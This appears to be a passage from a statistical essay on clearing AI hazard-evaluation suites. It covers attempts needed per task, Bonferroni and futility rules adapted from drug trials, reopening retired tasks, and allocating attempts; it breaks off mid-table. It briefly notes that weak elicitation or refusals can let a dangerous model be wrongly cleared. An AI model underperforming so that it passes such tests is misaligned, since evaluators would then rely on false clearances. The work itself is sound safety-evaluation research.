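Evaluators have a reason to correct for multiple tests if they want to publish a verdict on every task, and not only on the suite. Suppose that twenty of the forty tasks are exactly at the threshold and twenty are harmless. The evaluators have essentially no chance of clearing the whole suite by mistake, because all twenty dangerous tasks would have to pass. But with 299 attempts per task, they will wrongly clear one dangerous task on average, and they have a 64% chance of wrongly clearing at least one.

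Bonferroni's method prevents this by testing each task at 0.125%. Each task then needs 666 straight failures, which is ln(0.00125) / ln(0.99) rounded up. Forty tasks need 26,640 attempts instead of 11,960. The chance of any mistaken "clear" label is then at most 5%, whichever tasks are dangerous.

Rubin (2026) argues in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* that separate claims don't need a correction. He gets the same 64% for twenty independent tests at 5%, but says this number applies only to a claim about the family as a whole. A researcher who makes a claim about one hypothesis has one chance of being wrong about it, however many others they test, so the error rate for that claim stays at 5%.

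For someone interested in one particular task, this seems right. A security team that wants to know whether the model can attack its own kind of server has no reason to demand more evidence just because the evaluator also tested 39 other kinds. But a developer who plans to relax safeguards on every task labelled "clear" needs the entire list to be correct, because a mistake anywhere on it could cause harm.

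An evaluator may also want to label tasks "dangerous" where the evidence supports it and leave the rest undecided. This requires testing two opposite hypotheses for each task, or eighty in all. *Simultaneous testing of hypotheses and alternatives* (2025) shows that, under suitable conditions, the evaluator can divide alpha by forty, the number of pairs, instead of by eighty, because a task can't be both dangerous and harmless and so at most forty of the hypotheses are true. With 666 attempts per task, the evaluator would label a task "clear" after no successes and "dangerous" after 17 or more, and would otherwise leave it undecided.

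*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) is the most direct treatment of these corrections for AI. As in the single-task case, it uses a one-sided test of whether a capability is absent, measured against a safety threshold p0. It derives exact tests for k successes in n independent trials, along with a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It also gives Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating m capabilities at once.

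Dividing alpha by m makes sense when a developer makes separate negative claims, such as "this model can't help make a biological weapon" and "this model can't break into a power company's network", and different people will act on different claims. The correction keeps the chance that at least one claim is wrong at or below alpha. A developer who makes only one claim, that all m capabilities are absent, doesn't need the correction, for the same reason that an evaluator doesn't need it to clear a suite.

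In its basic form, Simes's test would start from the null hypothesis that all m capabilities are present. Rejecting this would establish only that at least one of them is absent, which offers little reassurance because the others could still be present. To support claims about particular capabilities, the evaluator has to use the test inside a stepwise method such as Hochberg's.

The other reason for a stricter standard is to limit the remaining risk in a cleared suite. Under the earlier assumptions, with an independent 5% chance of danger on each task, more attempts affect this risk as follows.

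| Straight failures required per task | Chance that a task at the threshold passes | Remaining risk after clearing the suite |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 5% | 10% |
| 370 | 2.4% | 5% |
| 532 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 666 | 0.12% | 0.3% |

So Bonferroni's 666 attempts per task are more than necessary if the goal is to keep this risk below 5%. An evaluator who can defend an estimate of the initial danger can calculate the number of attempts directly. Most will find that estimate hard to defend, and Bonferroni's method gives them a simple way to be cautious, although it can't guarantee any particular remaining risk. The table leaves out harmless tasks that fail to pass. If the harmless tasks had true rates of 0.1% rather than zero, many harmless suites would stay uncleared, and the remaining risk after 299 attempts per task would be about 13%.

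### Averages and maximums

Benchmark results are usually averages over tasks, which are a poor summary for the any-pathway rule. If the model succeeds 30% of the time on one task and never on the other 39, its average success rate is 0.75%, which is below the 1% threshold. In 11,960 attempts it would succeed about 90 times, few enough to conclude with confidence that the average is below the threshold and pass the suite. But an attacker who tried the one dangerous task would usually succeed within three attempts.

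A test of the average also needs suspiciously few attempts. If the model fails all eight attempts at each of the forty tasks, 320 in total, that is enough to conclude that the average is below 1%. But a model with a 10% success rate on one task would fail all eight attempts at it 43% of the time. Testing the median would be worse, because the median could be zero even if the model succeeded every time on 19 of the forty tasks.

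The maximum can't hide a dangerous task this way. Drug trials involve the same choice. *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* describes a MAX test, which uses the largest standardised effect on any endpoint. This is equivalent to using the smallest p-value, and it can detect a benefit that appears on only one endpoint.

The highest observed success rate in a hazard suite tends to overstate the highest true rate. If the true rate is 0.5% on each of forty tasks, and the model makes 299 attempts at each, there is a 93% chance that it succeeds at least four times on at least one task, for an observed rate of 1.3% or more. A faulty scoring program on a single task can also cause a false alarm. Averaging the rates across tasks would dilute that error and a real danger equally.

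To clear a suite, the evaluator needs an upper limit on the highest true rate across its tasks. After n straight failures, the upper confidence limit for a single task is 1 − alpha^(1/n), a standard formula that *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives alongside the exact test. The evaluator calculates a limit for every task at the full alpha and uses the largest as the limit for the suite. This is valid because the largest limit can be below the highest true rate only if the limit for the task with that rate is also too low. With 299 straight failures on every task, the suite's limit is just under 1%. If one task had two successes in its 299 attempts, the limit would rise to about 2.1%.

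Separate limits for all forty tasks are more informative when the results differ, but the evaluator needs a correction for all of them to hold simultaneously. Schultzberg recommends Bonferroni's method because it gives every metric a usable interval. Holm's procedure finds more effects, but its intervals are uninformative for exactly the metrics where it finds them. With Bonferroni's method, 299 straight failures on a task support a limit of 2.2% for that task.

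Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, also model AI testing using a maximum, but theirs is the maximum severity of danger rather than the maximum success rate. They assume that tests can be ranked on a single scale from mild to severe dangers. Their estimate of how dangerous a system is, the "supremum of danger", is the highest level at which any test detects a danger. They also assume that there are no false positives, meaning that no test detects a danger beyond the system's true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

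How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests at each level, r(y). If the system's true level is yₜ, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ.

Setting y to the danger threshold gives the chance of missing that the system has crossed it. If the sensitivity is a constant 0.5 and the system is five units above the threshold, this chance is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. Weak tests can therefore catch a system that is far above the threshold, provided they cover the whole range between the threshold and the system's level.

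Gaps in coverage do more damage. Bova and colleagues simulate a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. The weaker of their two sets of tests has just under a 10% chance of never detecting that the threshold has been crossed. When they reduce its sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. When they also move the threshold above the point where sensitivity drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

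The any-pathway rule doesn't need the single scale that Bova and colleagues use, since a suite's forty tasks may be unrelated routes to the same harm. But it is one-sided in the same way as their estimate. A detection shows that a system has reached at least a certain level, but a lack of detections doesn't set an upper limit on what it can do unless the evaluator knows how sensitive the tests are. Bova and colleagues leave the opposite estimate, of what a system can't do, to future work.

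## How much more effort does it take to clear every task?

Holding false clearance to 5% takes 299 attempts per task, or 11,960 across the forty tasks, but a model can be well below the threshold on every task and still have almost no chance of being cleared. Suppose its true success rate on each task is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold. The probability that it fails all 299 attempts on one task is 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74%. To be cleared, it must fail every attempt on all forty tasks, and the probability of that is 0.999¹¹⁹⁶⁰, or about 6 in a million.

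A drug that needs two successes at 80% power each has the same problem, though its joint power only falls to 64%. Trial planners respond by enrolling more patients. For the evaluator, adding attempts alone would make clearance harder, because each is another chance for a stray success. The evaluator also has to change the rule so that a few successes don't block clearance.

### Allowing a few successes

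Let c be the number of successes that the evaluator will tolerate in n attempts. A task exactly at the threshold must still pass no more than 5% of the time, so n has to be large enough that

Σ C(n, i) × p0ⁱ × (1 − p0)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ alpha, summing from i = 0 to c,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n attempts succeed. The power to clear the task is the same sum with the true rate in place of p0. For a given c, extra attempts reduce both sums, so the best n is the smallest one that meets the condition.

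Engineers use this rule to test equipment. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010) provides code for it, written at the US Army Research Laboratory for statisticians whose clients hope to prove reliability with ten runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a system works at least 90% of the time takes 29 runs with no breakdowns, or 46 with one. In a hazard suite, a success by the model counts as a breakdown.

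With a threshold of 1% and true rates of 0.1%, the rule gives the following results.

| Successes allowed per task | Attempts per task | Power to clear one task | Power to clear all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74.1% | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 473 | 91.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 628 | 97.4% | 35% |
| 3 | 773 | 99.2% | 72% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.8% | 91% |

For example, with 473 attempts the model has a 62.3% chance of no successes and a 29.5% chance of exactly one, so it has a 91.8% chance of at most one. That is enough for an evaluator with a single task who wants at least 80% power. For forty tasks, the first design to reach 80% allows up to four successes in 913 attempts per task, or 36,520 attempts in all, about three times the original plan. At 10 million tokens per attempt, it would use roughly 365 billion tokens.

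The larger test works better because it more clearly separates a task at the threshold from one with a 0.1% success rate. In 299 attempts, the first task averages three successes and the second averages 0.3, and their results often look alike. In 913 attempts, the averages are 9.1 and 0.9.

The evaluator has to fix c before starting. Suppose an evaluator plans for 299 attempts with no successes, but extends the test to 473 after one success and to 628 after two. A task at the threshold then has three chances to pass, and passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

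Clearing a task may also be hard to defend in public when the model has succeeded at it four times, for example by breaking into a server. Four successes in 913 attempts are good evidence that the success rate is below 1%, so the verdict is correct if 1% is the rate at which the ability becomes worrying. Someone who finds any success alarming has a lower threshold in mind, and should set p0 to that threshold and run the extra attempts it requires.

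### From one task to a hundred

If the results on different tasks are independent and the evaluator wants 80% power to clear all K harmless tasks, each task must clear with probability 0.8^(1/K). The chance of wrongly holding back any one task can therefore be at most 1 − 0.8^(1/K), which is close to 0.22/K when K is large. This limit is 20% for one task and about half a percent for forty.

| Tasks | Miss budget per task | Successes allowed per task | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Actual joint power |
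|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 473 | 473 | 92% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 2 | 628 | 3,140 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 3 | 773 | 7,730 | 92% |
| 40 | 0.56% | 4 | 913 | 36,520 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.22% | 5 | 1,049 | 104,900 | 93% |

Clearing a hundred tasks takes only 2.2 times as many attempts per task as clearing one. Each extra success that the evaluator allows cuts the chance of a miss to about a third and requires roughly 150 more attempts per task. Testing ten times as many tasks therefore means allowing about two more successes, whether the suite grows from one task to ten or from ten to a hundred. The total number of attempts grows somewhat faster than the number of tasks, K, and most of that growth comes from having more tasks to test.

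The actual power exceeds 80% because c has to be a whole number. An evaluator can save attempts by mixing the designs, since each task needs only its own valid test. Allowing three successes on 22 of the 40 tasks and four on the other 18 takes 33,440 attempts and gives almost exactly 80% power.

These totals also depend heavily on the model's true success rates. If those rates were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, allowing one success in 473 attempts per task would clear all forty tasks about 96% of the time, using 18,920 attempts in total. If the model couldn't do any of the tasks, even the original plan would always clear the suite.

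### Tasks close to the threshold

The required effort rises steeply as a task's true rate approaches the threshold. The next table shows how much effort it takes to clear a single task with at least 80% power.

| True success rate | Successes allowed | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 473 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 628 |
| 0.3% | 4 | 913 |
| 0.5% | 12 | 1,941 |
| 0.8% | about 120 | about 14,000 |
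| 0.9% | about 545 | about 58,000 |

For the larger tests, a standard approximation explains the pattern:

n ≈ [1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p0 − p)²,

where p is the true rate, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error limit and 0.842 to 80% power. The denominator is the square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold. Moving from 0.8% to 0.9% halves the gap and so makes the test about four times as long. At the threshold itself, no number of attempts helps, because the test is designed to pass such a task at most 5% of the time.

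A single task with a higher true rate can therefore greatly reduce the power to clear a whole suite. If all 40 tasks have true rates of 0.1%, 913 attempts per task give 91% power to clear the suite. If one task's rate is 0.5% instead, that task clears only 52% of the time, and the suite's power falls to 47%. If its rate is 0.8%, the suite's power falls to 13%.

To restore the joint power to 80%, the evaluator could keep 913 attempts on each of the 39 easy tasks (35,607 in total) and make more attempts on the last one. That task would need about 2,400 attempts if its rate were 0.5%, 18,000 if it were 0.8% and 75,000 if it were 0.9%. At 0.9%, it would take about twice as many attempts as the other 39 together.

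That calculation assumes the evaluator knows which task is hard. An evaluator who doesn't know, and wants to be prepared for a rate of 0.8% on any task, has to plan about 14,000 attempts on every task, or 560,000 in total. The evaluator can avoid much of this waste by using interim looks and shifting attempts towards the doubtful tasks, provided the rules for both are set beforehand.

It's also doubtful that the hardest cases are worth the effort. The 1% threshold isn't so exact that a rate of 0.9% would be reassuring. If clearing a task looks likely to need tens of thousands of attempts, treating it as dangerous will often take less effort than proving that its rate is just below 1%.

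### What trials show about correlation

The calculations so far assume that results on different tasks are independent. In clinical trials, results on different endpoints are usually correlated because they come from the same patients, and someone whose pain improves is more likely to sleep better too. Zhang's *Power and Sample Size Estimation in Clinical Trials with Multiple Co-primary Endpoints* uses simulated trials to find out how much this correlation matters. The figures below are the total numbers of patients needed for 90% power when the drug improves every endpoint by a fifth of a standard deviation.

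| Co-primary endpoints | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,052 | 1,052 | 1,052 |
| 2 | 1,295 | 1,256 | 1,193 |
| 3 | 1,433 | 1,360 | 1,268 |
| 4 | 1,538 | 1,454 | 1,325 |
| 5 | 1,609 | 1,506 | 1,362 |

A trial with five independent endpoints needs 53% more patients than a trial with one. The increase is 29% if the endpoints have a correlation of 0.8, and zero if they are perfectly correlated, because the drug would then succeed on all of them or fail on all of them. Sozu, Sugimoto and Hamasaki (2011), in *Sample size determination in clinical trials with multiple co-primary endpoints*, found that at the more usual 80% power, strong correlation reduces the sample size by 11% for two endpoints and 16% for three.

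Even strong correlation therefore reduces the required sample size fairly little, and not at all when one endpoint is much harder to meet than the other. Zhang's trial with effects of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations needs 784 patients for 80% power whether the correlation is 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, almost the same number as the weaker endpoint would need alone. Similarly, a task near the danger threshold largely determines how much effort it takes to clear a whole hazard suite.

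Planners rarely know the correlation in advance. *Two Continuous Co-Primary Endpoints*, the manual for trial-planning software, recommends assuming a low one, because overestimating it leaves the trial with too few patients. Assuming independence is therefore cautious when the true correlation is positive, though it makes the trial somewhat larger than necessary.

Adding tasks to a hazard suite increases the work far more than adding endpoints to a trial does, because each patient provides a result on every endpoint but each attempt provides a result on only one task. A trial with five endpoints needs about 50% more patients than a trial with one, while five tasks need more than six times as many attempts as one.

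Separate attempts at different tasks also have less reason to be correlated than outcomes in the same patient. Once the success rates are fixed, a lucky run on one task doesn't affect the next. Dependence would hardly matter for the 913-attempt design anyway. Each harmless task fails to clear 0.25% of the time, so the chance that any of the forty fails is at most 40 × 0.25%, or about 10%, however the results are related. The power to clear all forty is therefore at least 90%, compared with 91% under independence.

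Correlation matters more when the evaluator is unsure about the success rates, because a model that is good at one kind of network attack is probably good at others. Suppose each task has a 90% chance of a true success rate of 0.1% and a 10% chance of 0.3%. If the rates vary independently, about four of the forty tasks will have the higher rate, and the 913-attempt design will clear the suite 51% of the time. If all forty rates move together, it will clear the suite 82% of the time. The average success rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the higher rates all occur in the same few models.

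Some correlations make clearance less reliable. When attempts at the same task tend to fail together, their failures are weaker evidence that the model can't do that task. Weak elicitation across all the tasks can also lead evaluators to clear the whole suite even though the model is dangerous.

### When the budget is too small

An evaluator who can't run 36,520 attempts can test fewer tasks. Ten tasks need only 7,730 attempts for 92% power, and the original 11,960 attempts would cover fifteen tasks with 89% power. The claim then applies only to the tasks in the smaller suite. If each of the thirty omitted tasks had an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, there would be a 79% chance that at least one was dangerous.

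Raising the danger threshold also reduces the number of attempts needed. At p0 = 2%, the evaluator can allow two successes in 313 attempts per task, which gives 85% power with 12,520 attempts in total, about a third of the original number. But tasks in a cleared suite could then still have success rates of almost 2%. At a 2% success rate, someone who can try a task 100 times would succeed at least once 87% of the time, compared with 63% at 1%.

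Accepting lower confidence saves fewer attempts. If the evaluator lets a task at the threshold pass 10% of the time instead of 5%, a task can pass with up to three successes in 667 attempts, and the total falls to 26,680 attempts with 82% power. If each task independently has a 5% chance of being dangerous, as assumed earlier, the remaining risk in a cleared suite would rise from about 10% to 19%.

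If an evaluator cuts the number of attempts but still requires zero successes, the test loses most of its protection and gains almost no power. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide to pass-fail tests, mentions 100 units as the common-sense number for finding a 1% defect rate. With 100 attempts per task, a task at the 1% threshold would produce no successes 37% of the time. A suite of forty tasks with true success rates of 0.1% would still clear only 2% of the time.

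The remaining choice is to keep the standard and accept that the verdict may be "not cleared". With three successes allowed in 773 attempts per task, for example, the evaluator would make 30,920 attempts and fail to clear a harmless suite 28% of the time. The developer may then face a needless delay or extra safeguards. Unlike the other choices, this one doesn't weaken the meaning of a clearance, and a verdict of "not cleared" isn't a finding of danger.

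## How does a futility boundary work when every task must look hopeless?

The plan that tolerates four successes per task needs 36,520 attempts to clear forty tasks, and many of those attempts go to tasks the model has already failed hundreds of times. In a drug trial, researchers would use an interim analysis to stop early for futility. An evaluator can do the same for a task, but stopping for futility means clearing the task, and the suite is clear only when all forty tasks have been stopped this way.

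### One endpoint

The usual tool is conditional power, which is the probability that a trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, work through a trial with 85% power. Halfway through, its z-score is 0.3. (A z-score is the estimated benefit divided by its standard error, and this trial needs more than 1.96 at the end.)

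The first half of the data contributes 0.3 × √0.5, or 0.21, to the final z-score. If the drug works as well as the planners hoped, the final z-score will be 3.00 on average, so the second half should add 1.50, for an expected total of 1.71. The second half's contribution varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71. That leaves a 36% chance of ending above 1.96. In general,

CP = Φ((b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)),

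where t is the fraction of the data collected, b is the contribution so far, θ is the average final z-score under the assumed effect, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Conditional power depends heavily on θ. If the researchers assume the current trend will continue, θ is only 0.42 and conditional power is 1%. A common rule is to end a trial when conditional power falls below 20%, so with the same data, this trial would end under one assumption but not the other.

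Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend using the planners' original assumption because early trends are unreliable. In a trial with 90% power, the 20% rule under that assumption raises the chance of missing a working drug from 10% to at most 12.5%, however often the researchers look at the data. Under the current trend, the rule raises that chance to 30.6% with six looks.

The lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 had this problem. After about half of the planned events, conditional power was 10% under the current trend, though it would have been 62% under the original assumption. The monitoring board recommended ending enrolment. When researchers analysed the data the following year, the drug had a significant benefit (p = 0.0435). The reversal may have had other causes too, since the interim analysis used the investigators' assessments of whether the cancer had progressed and the final one used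 a central review.

Reverse conditional power does not require choosing an assumption. It is the probability of seeing interim results at least this bad in a trial whose final result is only just significant. One rule is to stop the trial when this probability is 2.5% or less. In LUME-Lung 2 it was 19%.

A futility rule is binding if the team must stop when the results cross the boundary, and non-binding if the team may continue. A binding rule slightly lowers the false-positive rate, because a trial stopped for futility can't lead to the approval of a useless drug. Planners could use the difference to relax the standard for success, but the calculation then holds only if the team always stops at the boundary. According to *Some group sequential trials from industry over the last 30 years* (Anderson, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), regulators prefer to calculate the false-positive rate as if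 the futility boundary didn't exist. The team can then continue past it, for example to collect safety data.

Published trials often leave out the details of their futility analyses. In *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, two-thirds of the trials claimed futility without giving any statistics. Eleven reported a conditional power, but only two of those stated their assumptions about future data.

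### One hopeless endpoint or all of them

A drug with co-primary endpoints has to succeed on every one, so one hopeless endpoint is enough to end the trial. *Designing an exploratory phase 2b platform trial in NASH* formalizes this rule for a fatty-liver disease trial. At each analysis, the researchers calculate, for each endpoint, the probability that the drug beats standard care by a chosen margin. The drug goes forward only if all these probabilities are high enough, and its testing ends if any is too low. Otherwise, testing continues.

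Freitag, Li and Rauch (2024), in *Optimal futility stopping boundaries for binary endpoints*, judge a boundary by its effect on power, how often it correctly stops the trial of a drug whose effect is too small to matter, and how often it wrongly stops the trial of a drug that works as hoped.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the kidney trial RENAAL had two co-primary endpoints, its composite outcome and death alone, with 1,260 patients and one interim look halfway. The planners accept wrongly stopping at most 2.5% of trials and losing at most five percentage points of power. Under these limits, the best boundaries stop the trial if the one-sided p-value is at least 0.43 for the composite or at least 0.44 for death. In simulations, they correctly stop only 11.7% of trials in which the drug reduces the death rate by 17% instead of the planned 26%. The customary limit of 0.5 on both endpoints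 correctly stops 9% of such trials, with a wrong-stop rate of 1.6%.

These limits are lenient because either endpoint alone can end the trial, so each adds to the risk of stopping wrongly. With alternative endpoints, the trial ends for futility only if every endpoint looks hopeless, which makes both wrong and correct stops rarer. If each endpoint of a useless drug looks hopeless half the time, independently of the others, two endpoints will both look hopeless 25% of the time, and four will all look hopeless about 6% of the time. The any-pathway rule similarly requires all forty tasks to look hopeless before elicitation stops.

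Combining the endpoints into one score makes early stopping easier, but it changes the question being tested. In *Multivariate Group Sequential Tests for Global Summary Statistics*, Burdon and Jaki (2024) give an example that tests whether a heart drug has any benefit on blood pressure or cholesterol. They multiply the two effects and end the trial for futility if the product is too small. That may be reasonable if the benefits reinforce each other. But a drug that greatly lowers blood pressure and leaves cholesterol unchanged has a true score of zero, so such a score could hide a single dangerous task, just as an average can.

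### Forty tasks at the first look

Testing a model on a hazard task resembles the trials that Freitag and colleagues study, in which every patient gets the drug and either responds or doesn't. Such trials often have two stages, and researchers stop after the first if too few patients respond. The model's attempts at a hazard task correspond to patients, and its successes to responses.

We can add an early check to the plan for forty tasks, again with a 1% danger threshold and true success rates of 0.1%. A task with no successes after 510 attempts crosses the first boundary, and the evaluator stops testing it. The other tasks continue to 921 attempts and cross the second boundary if they have at most four successes. A task with a true success rate of exactly 1% has a 0.6% chance of crossing the first boundary and a 5% chance of crossing at least one of the two. A harmless task has a 60% chance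 of crossing the first.

Under a simultaneous rule, testing ends early only if all forty tasks cross the futility boundary at the same look. The probability that they do so at the first look is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in a billion. The evaluator will almost always make all 36,840 attempts, 320 more than without the interim look.

Under a separate rule, the evaluator retires each task as soon as it crosses the futility boundary. On average, the evaluator retires 24 tasks at the first look and continues with 16. The expected total falls to about 27,000 attempts, a quarter less than the original plan's 36,520, while the power to clear the suite drops only from 91% to 90%.

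Retiring tasks separately doesn't weaken the protection against false clearance, because a dangerous task still has at most a 5% chance of being retired across the two looks combined.

Choosing when to take the first look involves the same trade-off as in RENAAL. Each plan below keeps the overall error at 5%, and retires a task at the first look only if it has had no successes, or at the second only if it has had four or fewer.

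| First look | Dangerous task retires there | Harmless task retires there | Second look | Average total for 40 tasks | Power to clear all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 attempts | 1.8% | 67% | 956 attempts | 23,300 | 89% |
| 510 attempts | 0.6% | 60% | 921 attempts | 27,000 | 90% |
| 688 attempts | 0.1% | 50% | 914 attempts | 32,000 | 91% |
| None | – | – | 913 attempts | 36,520 | 91% |

An early first look saves the most attempts if the tasks are as easy to clear as the evaluator expects, but it makes the test longer for tasks that stay open.

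The boundary saves computing rather than time. If the evaluator works on all the tasks in parallel, the evaluation ends when the last task does, and that task will almost always need the second look. More frequent looks help only a little, because each task needs a 98% chance of having retired by a given point for the whole suite to have a 50% chance of being finished by then.

### Every look is another chance to pass

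Extra looks, unlike extra tasks, do call for a correction, because a dangerous task needs to pass at only one of them.

A task at the threshold passes about 9% of the time if the evaluator can extend a 299-attempt test up to twice after successes. If the evaluator instead checks after 299, 473, 628, 773 and 913 attempts, and retires the task the first time its record would have passed a single test of that length, the figure rises to about 12%. The false clearance rate for the whole suite also rises to about 12% if the other 39 tasks are harmless enough to pass. An evaluator who kept checking this way forever would eventually clear every task exactly at the threshold.

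The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the looks, as Bonferroni's method divides it among endpoints. Course slides from the University of Washington (2023) describe a version for drug trials that allots 0.1% to each interim look and the rest to the final one. It works for any test statistic. For a hazard task with one interim look, it means retiring the task if the first 688 attempts all fail, or if there are at most four successes in 917 attempts. An exact calculation reduces the 917 to 914, so the simple method adds only three attempts to a task that reaches the final look.

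With more looks, planners often use a spending function, which sets how much of the permitted error they will have used by each look. In Burdon and Jaki's example, the trial is allowed to miss a working drug 10% of the time. They divide this over five equally spaced looks as 0.4%, 1.2%, 2%, 2.8% and 3.6%, so that they use little of it while there are few data. Using more of it early requires a larger trial. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues compare two spending functions for a trial with four looks, and the aggressive one needs about 34% more patients than the cautious one.

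In a hazard suite, the futility boundary is the one that can let a dangerous model through, which is usually worse than abandoning a useful drug. The evaluator can safely keep testing a task after it crosses this boundary, because the 5% false clearance rate already includes the chance that it crossed by luck. But evaluators may also have a boundary for declaring danger, such as ten successes on one task, and a developer may want to continue past it in the hope that later failures will outweigh the successes. So the evaluator should calculate the false clearance rate as if the danger boundary didn't exist, much as regulators ignore the futility boundary when they calculate the risk of a false approval in a drug trial. The plans in the table were calculated this way.

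### The chance that more effort would help

In elicitation, conditional power becomes the chance that the remaining budget would raise a task's success rate above p0. If the method stays the same, the success rate won't change, so conditional power is instead the chance that the remaining attempts would produce enough successes to keep the task from being cleared.

Projecting the current trend is even more misleading here than in LUME-Lung 2. After 100 straight failures, the observed success rate is zero, so the projected chance of any future success is also zero, as it would have been after one failure. If the evaluator instead assumes that the true rate is exactly 1%, there is a 91% chance of five or more successes in the remaining 813 of the 913 planned attempts.

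Reverse conditional power works well for this problem. Suppose that a task only just fails to clear, with five successes in 913 attempts. Those five are equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, whatever the true success rate. The chance that none of them falls in the first m attempts is

C(913 − m, 5) / C(913, 5).

This is 56% after 100 attempts and drops below 2.5% after 476. An evaluator could therefore retire a task after 476 straight failures without assuming anything about its success rate. Adding this early check to the 913-attempt plan raises the chance of clearing a task at the threshold from 5% to 5.4%, so the final test would need to be slightly longer.

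A better method could raise the success rate itself, and the attempts already made are weak evidence of whether one would. An evaluator therefore needs other evidence, such as the record of earlier elicitation work on similar tasks. Suppose a team has 60 past tasks on which a basic method failed hundreds of times, and a month of further work lifted three of them over the threshold. The estimated chance that a month of further work would succeed on a new task is 5%, but with so few cases it could be as high as 12%. The estimate applies only if the past tasks were comparable in difficulty and the new work is as skilled.

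Failed runs may also contain evidence. A model that completes four of five steps and then makes a formatting mistake is a much better candidate for more work than one that never finds the first step. Evaluators can give the model the missing step and check whether it finishes the task. They can also plot its progress against the token budget. If results are still improving with larger budgets when the money runs out, the evaluator has no good reason to call the task hopeless.

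The 20% limit from drug trials would be far too loose for a suite. If each of the forty tasks had an independent 20% chance of rising above the threshold with more work, the chance that none would is about 1 in 7,500. To keep the chance of at least one task rising above the threshold under 5%, each task's chance must be below about 0.13%. Supporting a number that small from past records alone would take roughly 2,300 comparable tasks, none of which had ever risen above the threshold. Unlike the limit on false clearance, this limit needs a correction for the number of tasks, because it applies to what further work would find on any of the forty.

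Assuming independence may overstate the problem. If a single new method would improve performance on either all the tasks or none of them, the chance of improvement for the suite is the same as for one task. Studying a few likely improvements closely would then be more useful than estimating forty separate chances. Even so, I doubt anyone can currently defend an estimate of 0.13%, and an evaluator who claims that further elicitation is futile is mostly relying on judgment.

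Ortega‐Villa and colleagues also distinguish whether a trial is likely to fail from whether its failure would be informative. The Covid-19 trial ACTIV-4B ended because only five of its 558 treated patients had any of the outcomes it was counting, too few to tell whether the drugs worked. A trial of the HIV vaccine AIDSVAX, by contrast, had enough data to show that the vaccine had little or no effect. An evaluation can end either way. If the model refused most requests or its tools kept crashing, more of the same runs may well be pointless, but the task should stay undecided because the failures don't show that the model lacks the ability.

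### Reopening a retired task

A retired task is clear only under the method the evaluator used. The evaluator should reopen it if a new method succeeds on another task that presented the same obstacle, if the logs turn out to contain refusals or scoring errors, or if attackers are likely to have a larger budget than the test allowed. The evaluator should also reopen it when there is a new version of the model, since further training can change the model's success rates.

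Reopening a task doesn't increase the risk of false clearance, as long as the task has to pass a complete new test under the better method. The old failures can't count towards that test, because they measured a different success rate. Repeating the full test with the same method on a task that failed to clear does increase the risk. It gives a task at the threshold another 5% chance of false clearance, for a total of almost 10%.

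If a new method could help with every task, the evaluator would have to reopen the whole suite, which would take about 27,000 more attempts. The evaluator can first try the method 50 times on each task, or 2,000 times in all. If the method has raised the success rate on some task to 10%, these trials will almost certainly include a success on that task. If it has raised the rate only to 1%, there is about a 60% chance that they won't. The trials can therefore give a reason to reopen a task, but they are too few to clear it under the new method.

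## Which task should get the next attempt?

An evaluator who retires tasks one at a time must choose after every attempt which remaining task to try next. Taking them in turn is simple, but it gives a task that looks hopeless as many attempts as one where the model has just succeeded twice. Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates, and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a hazard suite, the arms are tasks, the payouts are the model's successes, and the evaluator wants to know whether any arm's rate reaches the danger threshold p0.

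### The least effort that could be enough

The further a task's true rate is from the threshold, the faster attempts can settle which side it is on. The Kullback-Leibler divergence d(p, q) measures this speed. It is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one attempt provides against a success rate of q when the true rate is p:

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, ask whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. Turned upside down, their result gives the least effort that could settle whether the highest success rate in a suite is above p0. Suppose the evaluator always has to reach a verdict and accepts a probability δ of getting it wrong in either direction. The average number of attempts is then at least

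C / d(p_max, p0) if the highest rate, p_max, is above the threshold, and

C × [1/d(p₁, p0) + … + 1/d(p_K, p0)] if all K rates are below it,

where C = (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ), which is 2.65 when δ is 5%.

One task is enough to show danger, so the first formula includes only the most dangerous task. To clear the suite, the evaluator has to rule out danger on each of the forty tasks separately, using only attempts at that task as evidence. With a 1% threshold, the minimum number of attempts varies greatly.

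| True success rates | Minimum average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Most dangerous task at 5% | 64 |
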